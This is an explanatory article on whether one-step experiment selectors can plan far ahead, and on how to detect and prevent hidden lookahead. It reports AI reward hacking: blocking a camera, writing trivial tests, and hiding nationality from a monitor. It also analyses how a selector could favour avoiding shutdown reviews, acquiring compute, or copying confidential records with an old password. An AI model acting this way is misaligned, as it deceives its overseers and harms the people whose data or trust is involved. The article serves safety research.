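Changing the target can raise a question's score for what it reveals, but a build that always succeeds reveals nothing about any hidden cause, so its score is still zero. Sengupta's theorem is consistent with this because it assumes that every question is available from the start.

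Suppose instead that a build works only 90% of the time and that the hidden cause includes whether it works. Attempting the build then yields about 0.47 bits, so in the running example the selector would rank it above the direct test. This ranking is misleading because the score measures uncertainty about the tool, not what it makes possible. A useless tool with the same chance of failure would score just as high.

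It is harder to settle whether the context question counts as implicit far-sightedness. The selector meets the definition's first condition when compared with a strict score about the disease, because it chooses the context question when a test would rank highest under that score. The second condition requires the selector's choice to change when only the predictions about later steps change.

To check this, suppose that tests A and B each agree with the disease 75% of the time in both groups. Each question, if asked first, still reveals as much about the disease as before. But learning the group no longer shows which test to run, so a planner would skip the context question. If the hidden cause still includes the group, the context question reveals 1 bit about that cause and test A reveals only 0.189 bits, so the selector asks about the context anyway and wastes a question.

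On this evidence, the selector has no foresight. It picks experiments for what they reveal about the group, whether or not that information is useful, so its choice was far-sighted only because the group happened to be useful. The nuisance example also shows that the selector doesn't account for usefulness. Such a selector also can't accept an immediate loss for a distant payoff unless the first step reveals part of the hidden cause.

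The case for counting the choice as far-sighted rests on how the model learns its hidden cause. After the change to the tests, the group no longer helps to predict any other result, so a model chosen for its predictions would tend to drop the group when retrained. The context question would then score zero, and the selector would run a test instead. Over the whole cycle of learning and choosing, the choice therefore depends on how later tests behave. In the original problem, the selector would also choose like a planner even if an engineer had capped its horizon to keep its choices short-sighted.

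The selector's task is to name the disease, and retraining hasn't changed what each available question can reveal about the disease. With the disease as the target, a selector that relearns its hidden cause can meet the second condition, while one with a fixed hidden cause gets far-sighted results without looking ahead. If the comparison used the hidden cause as its target instead, more than the later predictions would have changed, because retraining changes the hidden cause and therefore what test A's current result reveals about it.

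## Whether foresight by prediction carries the risks of long-horizon planning

A selector that builds an instrument because of a forecast about later results carries out a multi-step plan, even though it never compares one plan with another. If engineers capped its horizon to prevent harmful plans, the cap may no longer do its job. The argument has four steps:

1. The cap exists to stop harmful multi-step plans.
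2. A score that includes foresight can be highest for the steps such a plan needs.
3. The selector always takes the step with the highest score.
4. It therefore carries out the plan, one step at a time.

Bengio and colleagues suggested short horizons to limit the risks of long-horizon planning, but capping the horizon does not remove them completely. A short-sighted selector can complete a long plan by accident if each step also looks good on its own, and some harm takes only one step. For instance, if confidential patient records would settle a question, and copying and reading them counts as one action, the strict information score may rank that action first.

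By definition, the selector takes the highest-scoring step. If the forecast is accurate enough at every step, the selector also completes the plan, as it did with the instrument. The plan is still limited to actions on the selector's list, so a system that can only order blood tests can't acquire a server, whatever it predicts. It is still disputed whether a far-sighted score favors harmful plans as readily as useful ones.

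### Ngo and Shah on one-step training

In 2020, AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated this point in the context of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. In one-step training, a supervisor scores each action when the agent takes it, and the agent learns to maximize that score alone.

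Ngo argued that one-step training offers no inherent protection against the risks of long-horizon planning, because it can still produce an agent that thinks ahead. A supervisor who wants a competent agent has to score actions by their expected long-term results. The agent then does best by working out which actions lead to good results later, which is the same reasoning that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards.

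Shah agreed but saw a different benefit. In his view, small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic policy the best one, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards favor gaining resources and control, because these help with almost any goal, but approval favors them only if the supervisor approves of them.

Small scoring errors can add up when a system maximizes its total score over many steps, but one-step training never adds them together. Suppose a selector has 50 steps, and answering a question takes 20 of them and earns 1 point. A bookkeeping error adds 0.1 points for every calibration run. Calibrating for all 50 steps earns 5 points, while answering the question and calibrating for the other 30 steps earns 4, so a system that maximizes the total never answers the question. Now suppose a supervisor gives 1 point to each step of real work and 0 to each calibration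 run, with the same error of 0.1. Real work then scores higher at every step, 1 to 0.1.

Ngo's answer was about how the supervisor knows which steps to approve. A supervisor who rates each first step by the points it will lead to would make the same mistake as the long-term planner and prefer calibration. Ngo thought supervisors of competitive agents would have to predict outcomes this way. If they could recognize and disapprove of an unauthorized grab for power, they could also penalize it through an ordinary reward.

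Ngo added that predicting outcomes exposes the supervisor to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include persuasive propaganda for AI. To rate the opening, the supervisor has to imagine the rest, and may approve of the opening because the imagined propaganda is persuasive. A vaguer prediction might not persuade anyone, but Ngo expected it would also be too vague for rating other detailed plans, such as which nuts and bolts to make for a rocket months in advance.

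Another participant objected that many nearly independent approvals would have to combine into one dangerous policy. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't independent, because each depends on the same prediction of where the plan leads. For example, if a harmful plan needs ten approvals and each has an independent 50% chance of being wrongly granted, the plan succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, but it succeeds half the time if one false belief determines all ten.

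Ngo and Shah broadly agreed that their disagreement was about whether a supervisor can judge an action in some way other than estimating its consequences. Shah thought one can, partly because he expected supervisors with AI assistance to be more capable than the agents they train. A forecast of value-to-go estimates only consequences, so this defense of one-step training doesn't extend to a selector that relies on one.

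### MONA and its theorem

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed Shah's side of the argument into a training method, with Shah as senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, the agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together.

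The main theorem compares an agent's control incentives under ordinary reinforcement learning and under MONA. The proof uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. An agent has a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to something that counts in its score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has control incentives over those two and over the state its action immediately produces, but not over later states or rewards.

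The agent can still gain by manipulating the approval, for instance by making a human rater wrongly believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also holds only if the approval does not depend on what happens later. If an overseer waits to see the result before approving, the action affects the approval through the later states, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states.

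A second theorem shows that an agent without these incentives can still follow a best long-term policy. MONA produces such an agent if the approval equals the future value under the best long-term policy. This is the Bellman equation again, with the overseer supplying the forecast of future value. Whether the agent is safe depends on which reward the overseer forecasts.

Camera Dropbox, a small grid game in the paper, shows the difference. The agent should push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. The recorded reward is 1 per box minus 0.01 per step. Suppose the intended route takes 5 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 15. The recorded totals are 0.95 and 1.85, so blocking the camera looks better. The intended reward counts the second box as −1 instead of +1, which makes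 the totals 0.95 and −0.15.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the best policy for the intended reward, and the one-step agent learned to push in one box. Their second theorem implies that the same agent would have learned to block the camera if they had calculated the approval from the best policy for the recorded reward.

### What the experiments found

In Camera Dropbox, agents blocked the camera more often as their optimization horizon grew. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates from the data released for a neural-network version. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA, those rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA training also removed the behavior from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start.

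The other two environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. It received a higher recorded reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten training runs per method.

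In the other environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 1 point. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that level in five runs. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, with monitor penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 1. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, that agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that it was passing on nationality in a hidden form.

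The monitor may not have caused the agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, and the agent still hid nationality. They suggest the model already tended not to mention it.

These results show that one-step training can remove a multi-step hack when the approval gives the hack no advantage. They are weaker evidence of how often real approval would meet that condition. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said he thought the scoring model for the programming tests probably also favored more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If trivial and thorough tests had earned the same approval, only the initial habits of the model writing the tests would have kept it from writing trivial ones.

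### When approval depends on outcomes

In the experiment most relevant to a forecasting selector, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the source of the approval. They gave each summary in the loan environment to a frozen copy of a decision-making model and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The agent still learned one step at a time and received no credit for its own later decision, but multi-step reward hacking returned, and the results again depended on the applicant's nationality.

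The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. In this dataset, the correct decision was to reject every English applicant, including those with healthy finances. A slightly more skeptical summary could lead the frozen model to reject such an applicant, which earned 1 point instead of −1. The agent did not need to plan for the second step, because the approval signal already included its result.

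The hack in this experiment required little coordination. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning also first produced summaries that swayed a frozen model, and only later developed a code that worked best when the same agent made both choices. Outcome-based approval therefore brought back a way of exploiting a predictable successor, but the experiment doesn't show that it would bring back every kind of coordinated plan. An experiment selector often has a predictable successor, such as a colleague who analyzes the data it collects.

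Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval by expected safety, but they do not test the ranking. They expect approval to be safest when overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves. The next safest options are predicting how useful the action will be to the agent, then relying on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. It is riskier for overseers to base approval on the result of actually finishing the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, or of letting the AI finish it in a simulator. The riskiest option is to base approval on the agent's full real outcome, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

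Through the prediction market, expected outcomes can influence approval. In the loan example, a trader might notice the hidden nationality and bet that the decision will earn a high reward. The market price would rise, and an overseer who followed it would approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem in training, where rewarding only the final result leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, so agents can discover shortcuts.

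Heath tested approval from a learned model with two classifiers. One predicted whether an action belonged to intended behavior, the other predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and approval was the difference between their outputs. In the best run, the agent showed no hacking but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. The classifiers also learned from examples labeled as hacks, so the test did not cover hacks that nobody had recognized.

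### Why the source of foresight matters

Filan identified a dangerous middle level of knowledge, where the overseer can predict that a plan will earn high reward but can't see what is wrong with how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward gives a harmful plan no special approval, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad route disapproves. In Filan's example, an AI makes a mildly intoxicating chemical. An overseer who correctly predicts giving a favorable review later, but doesn't recognize that the intoxication will be the reason, may approve of the first step now.

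Lindner accepted the logic but thought a human overseer was more likely to have one of the two safer levels of knowledge. He also argued that training makes small local improvements, so it would rarely find such a plan even if that plan would receive the most approval.

A forecast of value-to-go is always at this middle level, because it is a single number that predicts how much will follow but not how. Making the number more accurate doesn't add the missing information. The sources of foresight therefore differ in which harmful plans they can favor:

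| Source of foresight | Why a step scores highly | How a harmful plan can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Search with a world model | It begins the sequence with the best predicted total | The total leaves out or mismeasures something important |
| An overseer's judgment | The overseer expects it to help | The overseer is misled, or foresees the result but not the route |
| A model trained on outcomes | Similar steps led to high totals in the data | The total is faulty, or the data gives the step undue credit |

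A search can discover a harmful route that nobody has ever taken. A model trained on fixed records of past outcomes is safer in this respect, because it may not have learned anything that would make it rate that route highly. This advantage shrinks if the selector keeps learning from its own results. Once it has taken a harmful route by chance and scored well, the forecast rises for the step that led there, then for the step before that.

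Scoring experiments by how much they reveal about a hidden cause carries less of this risk, because acquiring a resource earns no credit if the acquisition itself reveals nothing about that cause.

### Instruments, data and computing

These distinctions apply most clearly to experiments that bring more instruments, data or computing. A forecast of later discoveries can lead a selector to pursue all three, often because the forecast is right.

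In the running example, the instrument reduces the steps needed for one answer from 37 to 3. Suppose a more elaborate instrument takes 40 builds, but then answers every question of the same kind with one exact test. An accurate forecast favors building it only if the score counts enough future questions.

| Questions counted | Cost with direct tests | Cost with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 41 |
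| 2 | 74 | 42 |
| 10 | 370 | 50 |

With one question, the selector does not build the instrument, but with ten it would build it even if construction took up to 359 steps. Computing and broad data access are useful for many more kinds of questions than one instrument is, so a score that counts all future discoveries can favor acquiring them before anyone has decided what to study. If the forecast is limited to one question, they add no further value once that question is answered. Tong and colleagues set out to predict citations over all future years, and a forecast of that quantity has no such endpoint.

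The same score can favor protecting the project from interruption. If there is a 20% chance that managers will end the project at the next review, and ten discoveries would otherwise follow, avoiding the review is worth two expected discoveries. If an available action would prevent or delay the review, the selector may favor it even when the forecast is accurate and the selector has no goal of surviving.

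Acquiring resources can be harmless when the selector asks for them and people decide whether to grant them. The danger increases when the score doesn't distinguish permitted means from unpermitted ones. Suppose a set of medical records would settle a question. Applying for access takes five steps, and copying the records with an old password takes one. Reading them takes one more step either way, for totals of six and two, so an accurate forecast of the number of steps favors copying. The strict one-step score gives both ways of obtaining access zero, because neither reveals anything until the selector reads the records. The one-step cap therefore protected against favoring copying in this case, and the forecast removes that protection.

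Penalties for getting caught prevent theft only if they are likely enough. If discovery of the theft would set the selector back 100 steps, copying takes more steps on average than applying when the chance of discovery is above 4%. A selector that overestimates the chance at 10% applies for access, because it expects copying to take 12 steps. If the true chance is 1%, correcting the forecast lowers that to 3 steps, and the selector copies the records. A better world model therefore leads to a worse choice here, because only the overestimate had prevented the theft.

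A selector with accurate forecasts can also choose bad experiments if its measure of discovery is faulty. Heath suggests that automated experimenters rewarded for publishable results could learn to collect data selectively, use flexible stopping rules and revise hypotheses to fit the data. If a selector runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. An accurate forecast of significant results would therefore give this strategy a high score, and an overseer who judges experiments by significance would reward it too. An overseer who checks only whether researchers followed a preregistered plan might block it, but Heath notes that such a rule could be too restrictive to allow discoveries.

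Other acquisitions happen only because the forecast is wrong. Suppose laboratories that bought extra computing needed 10 further steps on average and the rest needed 30, entirely because the buyers had better staff. In one of the other laboratories, a selector can buy computing, which would take 5 steps. A forecast based on the averages predicts a total of 15 steps if it buys and 30 if it doesn't. But the computing does nothing for this laboratory, so buying would bring the true total to 35. The forecast fits the past records but mispredicts the effect of the purchase. Records in which some laboratories received computing by lottery would correct the forecast.

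Choosing the maximum also makes rare errors matter more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs of a language model. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score ranks the two common outputs correctly but overrates the third, which the model originally produced only 2% of the time. A system that maximizes the score always picks the third. Similarly, a selector could forecast nearly every routine experiment accurately and still choose an unusual request for administrator access, because that is the one option it badly overrates.

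## How hidden lookahead could be detected

A selector's choices may be far-sighted even if its code contains no search. The definition of implicit far-sightedness suggests a test. The tester changes only what can happen after the next experiment, keeping the cost and predicted result of every available experiment the same, and checks whether the selector's choice changes. A selector that uses a strict one-step score should choose the same experiment each time, because that score ignores later steps.

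Detecting hidden lookahead takes more than counting the builds a selector completes, which is the method Hassoon and Dredze suggest. A count covers only the first condition of the definition, because it includes instruments the selector bought by chance or from habit as well as those it bought because of a forecast.

### Removing the later experiment

The simplest check uses pairs of tasks that differ in one respect. In one version of the running example, two builds lead to an exact test. In the other, the same two builds produce a useless instrument because there is no exact test. The direct test scores 0.029 bits and the first build scores zero in both versions, so a strict selector runs the direct test each time.

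A selector that accurately forecasts the remaining cost behaves differently. When the exact test is available, its totals are 3 for building and 4 for testing, so it builds. When the exact test is unavailable, the first build is wasted and the totals are 38 for building and 37 for testing, so it tests. This selector meets both conditions because it departs from the strict choice in the first version and returns to it when only the later steps change.

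An unchanged choice is weaker evidence. If direct tests have already produced a lead of seven, even a selector with a perfect forecast would choose another direct test in both versions. A selector in the first round of self-prediction would also choose a direct test in both versions at the start, but it would finish an instrument that already had one build. The tester therefore needs to try several starting points and chains of different lengths.

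The selector's world model must also reflect the change. A model trained on records in which two builds always led to an exact test may still predict that test after the tester has removed it. Conversely, a language model given a shorter list of experiments may revise its estimate of the direct test's accuracy, which would alter the strict score. Before comparing choices, the tester should check that the model's predictions have changed for the later steps but not for the experiments available now.

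Some selectors also choose partly at random. If a selector picks the first build by chance 2.5% of the time, its choices will differ in about 5% of pairs even when the two tasks are identical. The tester can measure this rate with control pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as an unrelated tool. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues in a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used a similar comparison to examine unsanctioned behavior in 23 language models. It measured the effects of six strategically relevant features of the models' environment and six that were not.

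Suppose the rate of changed choices from noise alone is 5%, and the tester wants to detect a selector with a rate of 20%. If each pair has probability p of showing a change, the probability of at least four changes in 27 independent pairs is

$$P(X\ge 4)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{27}{k}p^k(1-p)^{27-k}$$

A tester who reports foresight after four or more changes in 27 pairs will, on average, wrongly flag 4.4% of selectors with p = 0.05 and catch 82% of those with p = 0.20. With 38 pairs and a threshold of five changes, the detection rate rises to 90%. A tester who doesn't know the noise rate and has to compare two selectors needs about 60 pairs for each to meet the same standard as the 27-pair test.

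The direction of the changes provides further evidence. Noise should produce as many changes one way as the other, while foresight should make the selector build mainly when the exact test exists. Each pair must also use a different problem, because 27 rewordings of one problem provide little more evidence than a single pair.

If the selector scores experiments by how much information they give about a hidden cause, the tester also has to decide whether to retrain the selector's world model on each version of the task. In the two-disease example, the selector's choice changed only after retraining.

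### Changing how many experiments remain

A tester can also keep the experiments the same and change how many the selector may still run. In the running example, with three steps left, building guarantees the right answer, while three direct tests give it 64.8% of the time. With two steps left, building leaves the selector with a blind guess, while direct tests give the right answer 60% of the time. A far-sighted selector that wants the best final answer should therefore switch from testing to building when the number of remaining steps rises from two to three.

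The strict score doesn't depend on the number of remaining steps, so a strict selector shouldn't switch. For a chain of n builds, a far-sighted selector should switch when n + 1 steps remain. A tester can check this with chains of several lengths. A selector that had merely learned to buy equipment early in a project would also respond to the number of remaining steps, but it would switch at the same point for every chain length.

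This test can miss some far-sighted selectors. For instance, a forecast of citations over all future years might not use the remaining budget as an input, so changing the budget would not change the choice. The test can also give a false alarm if the smaller budget rules out some of the current experiments, because even a strict selector would then have to change its choice.

### Changing only the forecast

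A tester with access to the selector's calculations can change the forecast directly and recompute the scores. In the running example, the totals for building and testing differ by one unit. Adding half a unit to the forecast cost of what follows the first build should leave the choice unchanged, while adding one and a half units should reverse it. If the choice switches when the added cost passes one unit, the forecast is determining the choice.

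The tester can also alter the self-model separately. A selector that was uncertain about its later choices made the first build only if it predicted more than about a 3% chance of finishing the instrument. Lowering that prediction from 5% to 2% should therefore stop it from building, even though the instrument is as useful as before. If the selector forecasts from past records of discoveries instead of a self-model, this change should have no effect.

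Many neural networks have no separate component for later predictions, so altering their internal activity may also change what they predict for the next experiment. The tester has to confirm that those next-experiment predictions stay the same. A far-sighted network can also pass this test if its developers trained it to maximize the information from a whole sequence of experiments. It may then choose the right first step without calculating a forecast at the time, so altering a separate forecast would have no effect, although the paired tasks might still reveal the foresight.

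### Habit or forecast

A selector may buy instruments because human scientists did so in its training data. It would then depart from the strict score without having forecast anything when it chose them. This is the most important alternative to hidden lookahead, because many automated selectors rely on language models trained on accounts of past research.

Removing the exact test can reveal only the simplest habit, which is to build the instrument whenever possible. A selector with that habit would build in both versions of the task. But scientists usually buy an instrument when they have a use for it, so a selector could learn to build whenever the task includes a test that requires the instrument. That selector would respond to the removal just as a forecaster would.

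To separate the two, the tester should keep the familiar cue but change what it leads to. For example, the list could still include a test that requires the instrument, but with that test right only 60% of the time, so that the instrument offers no advantage over direct testing. The tester could also raise the cost of the second build to 50, which makes direct testing cheaper.

| Version of the task | Strict score | Habit of always building | Habit of building when a test requires the instrument | Accurate forecast |
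|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tests | Builds | Builds | Builds |
| No test requires the instrument | Tests | Builds | Tests | Tests |
| The test that requires it is right only 60% of the time | Tests | Builds | Builds | Tests |
| The second build costs 50 | Tests | Builds | Builds | Tests |

The last two versions of the task distinguish the second habit from a forecast, and the original task shows that the selector builds when building is worthwhile. Altering the forecast inside the selector distinguishes the two more directly, because the change wouldn't affect a habit.

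A more detailed habit could still match every row. Scientists pay attention to price and accuracy, so a selector that imitates them may have learned to do the same. Unfamiliar instruments make this less likely, especially if the selector can learn what each one does only from the rules of the task. Participants in a discussion of the forum post *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* considered the same problem in language models, which may act far-sightedly because they imitate far-sighted people. One suggestion was to test them on material far from their training data, perhaps in an invented language.

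A selector could also rely on habit in familiar tasks and on forecasts in others, so finding habit in one set of tasks doesn't rule out foresight in another.

### Looking for lookahead inside networks

When behavior leaves the cause unclear, a tester can examine the network itself. In an early demonstration, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without the engine's usual search, so any lookahead had to happen inside the network. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. They then looked for signs of the third move in the best line of play, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

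Jenner and colleagues used a probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probe identified the square where the third move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. To find out whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity at that square with activity from a slightly different position. In one of the later layers, the average effect was large enough to lower a 50% probability of the right move to 13%. On average, the largest effect at an unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

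Jenner and colleagues chose positions where lookahead was likely and followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines. The behavior varied strongly with the position, so a test on only a few positions could easily miss it.

A forecast found inside a network may not determine the network's choice. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 puzzles in which the same network had the right move in an intermediate layer but chose another. On these puzzles, a probe could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Disrupting the lookahead also still lowered the probability of the right move. But the last layers favored safer play.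 When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

An experiment selector could similarly contain an accurate forecast that has little influence on its choices. Testing it only with a probe would overstate its foresight. Behavioral tests alone might miss the forecast, which the selector could start using after a small change in training. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, where false examples in the prompt, or a tendency to agree with the user, can lead a model to answer wrongly even though the correct answer can be read from its earlier layers.

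Work on Sokoban provides a more complete method. In this puzzle game, an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned by trial and error, without an explicit world model or a search routine. They trained probes to predict where the agent would move and push boxes, and watched those predictions develop into plans. They then altered the plans, and the agent followed the new ones. This last step is a working example of the altered-forecast test.

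The probes predicted future moves far more accurately from the agent's internal activity than from the board. The agent built its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues also found that the agent began forming these plans at the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computation before moving.

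In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located the plans more precisely in a network of the same type. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found 59 that stored future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

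They also tried to make the agent take a different action by changing its stored plan. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box movements but only 53.2% with those for the agent's own movements, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Changing the agent's movements through a probe had worked only 20.7% of the time. An intervention may therefore fail even when the network has a plan, because the tester changed the wrong component or changed the right one at the wrong moment.

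Predicting an agent's later actions from its internal activity is weaker evidence of planning. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict the next five actions of several Sokoban agents. For MuZero, which searches explicitly, giving the predictor the agent's plan raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Internal activity improved predictions only moderately, both for the type of agent that Bush and colleagues studied and for an agent that showed no sign of planning. The improvement could therefore come from internal activity that describes the board in a more convenient form, rather than from a plan, and Chung and colleagues leave the cause open.

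They also predicted the actions of agents without explicit search by running them in a learned simulation of the game. When the simulation was accurate, these predictions were even better than those based on the explicit planners' plans, but they lost more accuracy when the simulation was poor. A tester could use the same approach to see whether a selector would go on to finish an instrument, although this would not show why it makes its choices.

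These studies show that lookahead can be detected in a network, but they don't show that one-step selection produces it. The Sokoban agents learned from long-term rewards, and the chess network learned to imitate the results of a search. Both forms of training directly favor choices with good long-term consequences.

### Earlier tests of behavior

None of the published tests described here used a selector that chooses real experiments. The closest examples involve small learning programs and language models. A laboratory may have run such a test elsewhere.

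Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether learners meant to consider only the present would sacrifice immediate reward for later gains. One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
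| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. A short-sighted agent should therefore always defect, averaging −0.5 per round, although constant cooperation would earn 0. In a companion test, a predictor faces a similar trade-off, where a deliberately bad prediction makes a later target easier to predict.

Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each learner still optimized only its immediate result, but the replacements favored learners whose earlier choices had improved their later results. An experiment selector could become far-sighted in the same way if its developers repeatedly kept whichever version had made the most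 discoveries.

A simpler learner, which gave no weight to future rewards and had no such outer selection, also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It ignored its previous choice when estimating rewards. Because it usually repeated that choice, cooperation often followed cooperation and defection often followed defection, which made cooperation look about as rewarding as defection. The learner gave up immediate reward and gained later without forecasting anything, so a changed choice in a behavioral test can also come from a misleading correlation.

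Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which recommendations gradually changed users' interests and how often they used the service. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed its users faster and shifted their interests further. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence on users. This result fits the idea that learners become more far-sighted as their predictions improve, but it comes from a small simulation designed so that recommendations affected users.

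The simulation also shows that a good result on a simple test may not carry over. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that other learners received the benefits of their choices, greatly reduced the failures in both small tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

In language models, the corresponding question is whether a model will accept a less likely next word so that the words after it score better. In an Alignment Forum post, Murphy and a co-author tested this with 1,088 prompts that asked a model to choose at random between a helpful reply and a toxic one, labeled A and B, and measured only the probability of each label. Three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further on whole responses, gave the toxic reply's label a lower probability. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, as did the InstructGPT models when both replies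 were helpful or both were toxic.

Because the labels themselves are harmless, avoiding one could mean that the models anticipated the text that would follow. Murphy and the co-author later conceded that a short-sighted model could also avoid a label because it appears next to toxic text in the prompt. They also note that the prompts combine only about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates, so their error bars may understate the statistical uncertainty.

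The post proposes a follow-up that resembles the paired tasks above. In some prompts, the label alone would be a complete answer, while in others the model would also be expected to repeat the chosen reply. If the model steered harder in the second kind of prompt, that would suggest it takes the later text into account. The post describes this experiment as in progress and gives no results.

Readers disagreed about what counts as far-sighted. One argued that GPT-3 must anticipate later words, since choosing between "a" and "an" requires guessing the word that follows. Murphy replied that a model is still short-sighted if it anticipates later words only to better predict the next one. An experiment selector with a strict one-step score is also short-sighted, even if its world model represents distant events.

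Another reader described three models that avoid offensive replies. One follows an instruction in its prompt, another has learned to imitate the first, and the third was trained with rewards for whole conversations. All three would avoid a label that usually leads to offensive text, so the reader thought either all or none of them should count as short-sighted. Murphy thought the answer depended on whether a model's training had scored several words together.

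Under the two-condition definition, the answer does not depend on training. But the definition requires a strict score for comparison, and the readers had not agreed on an equivalent for a language model's choice of words. For an experiment selector, the tester can calculate that score from the cost and predicted result of each available experiment, once the target is fixed.

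## How hidden lookahead could be prevented, and at what cost

A developer who can calculate the strict one-step score can choose experiments by that score alone. This removes most hidden lookahead but brings back all the drawbacks of short-sighted selection. Other measures have smaller drawbacks, but most of them block only one of the three kinds of prediction that can produce foresight: forecasts of later discoveries, predictions from a self-model, and predictions about a hidden cause that shows where to look next.

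### Limiting what the score can count

The simplest way to prevent hidden lookahead is to score each candidate experiment with a fixed formula, such as expected information gain per unit of cost, that uses only that experiment's cost and predicted result. The world model may still forecast later discoveries or the selector's own choices, but the formula does not use those forecasts.

Foresight can still enter through the list of candidate experiments. Suppose a language model writes the list and includes "build the instrument and run the exact test" as a single experiment with a cost of 3. This yields 1 bit, or 0.33 bits per unit of cost, compared with 0.029 for a direct test, so the formula picks it. Hiring a contract laboratory that promises the answer for a cost of 5 would also score higher than the direct test, at 0.2 bits per unit, and the laboratory could plan as far ahead as it wanted.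 The developer therefore has to limit what counts as one experiment.

Lookahead can also enter through the formula's inputs. If developers train the world model to produce more discoveries as well as accurate predictions, it may learn to falsely predict that the first build will yield 0.05 bits, because that error makes the selector choose to build. Training the model only on the accuracy of each separate prediction avoids this.

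The choice of target also matters, because a score that counts information about a future event can reward controlling that event. Suppose the target is whether the laboratory will own a working instrument by Friday, which currently has a 50% chance. Building the instrument settles the question and removes 1 bit of uncertainty, but so does smashing the parts. Limiting the target to facts about the present world removes the reward for control, because no test can change which disease a patient already had.

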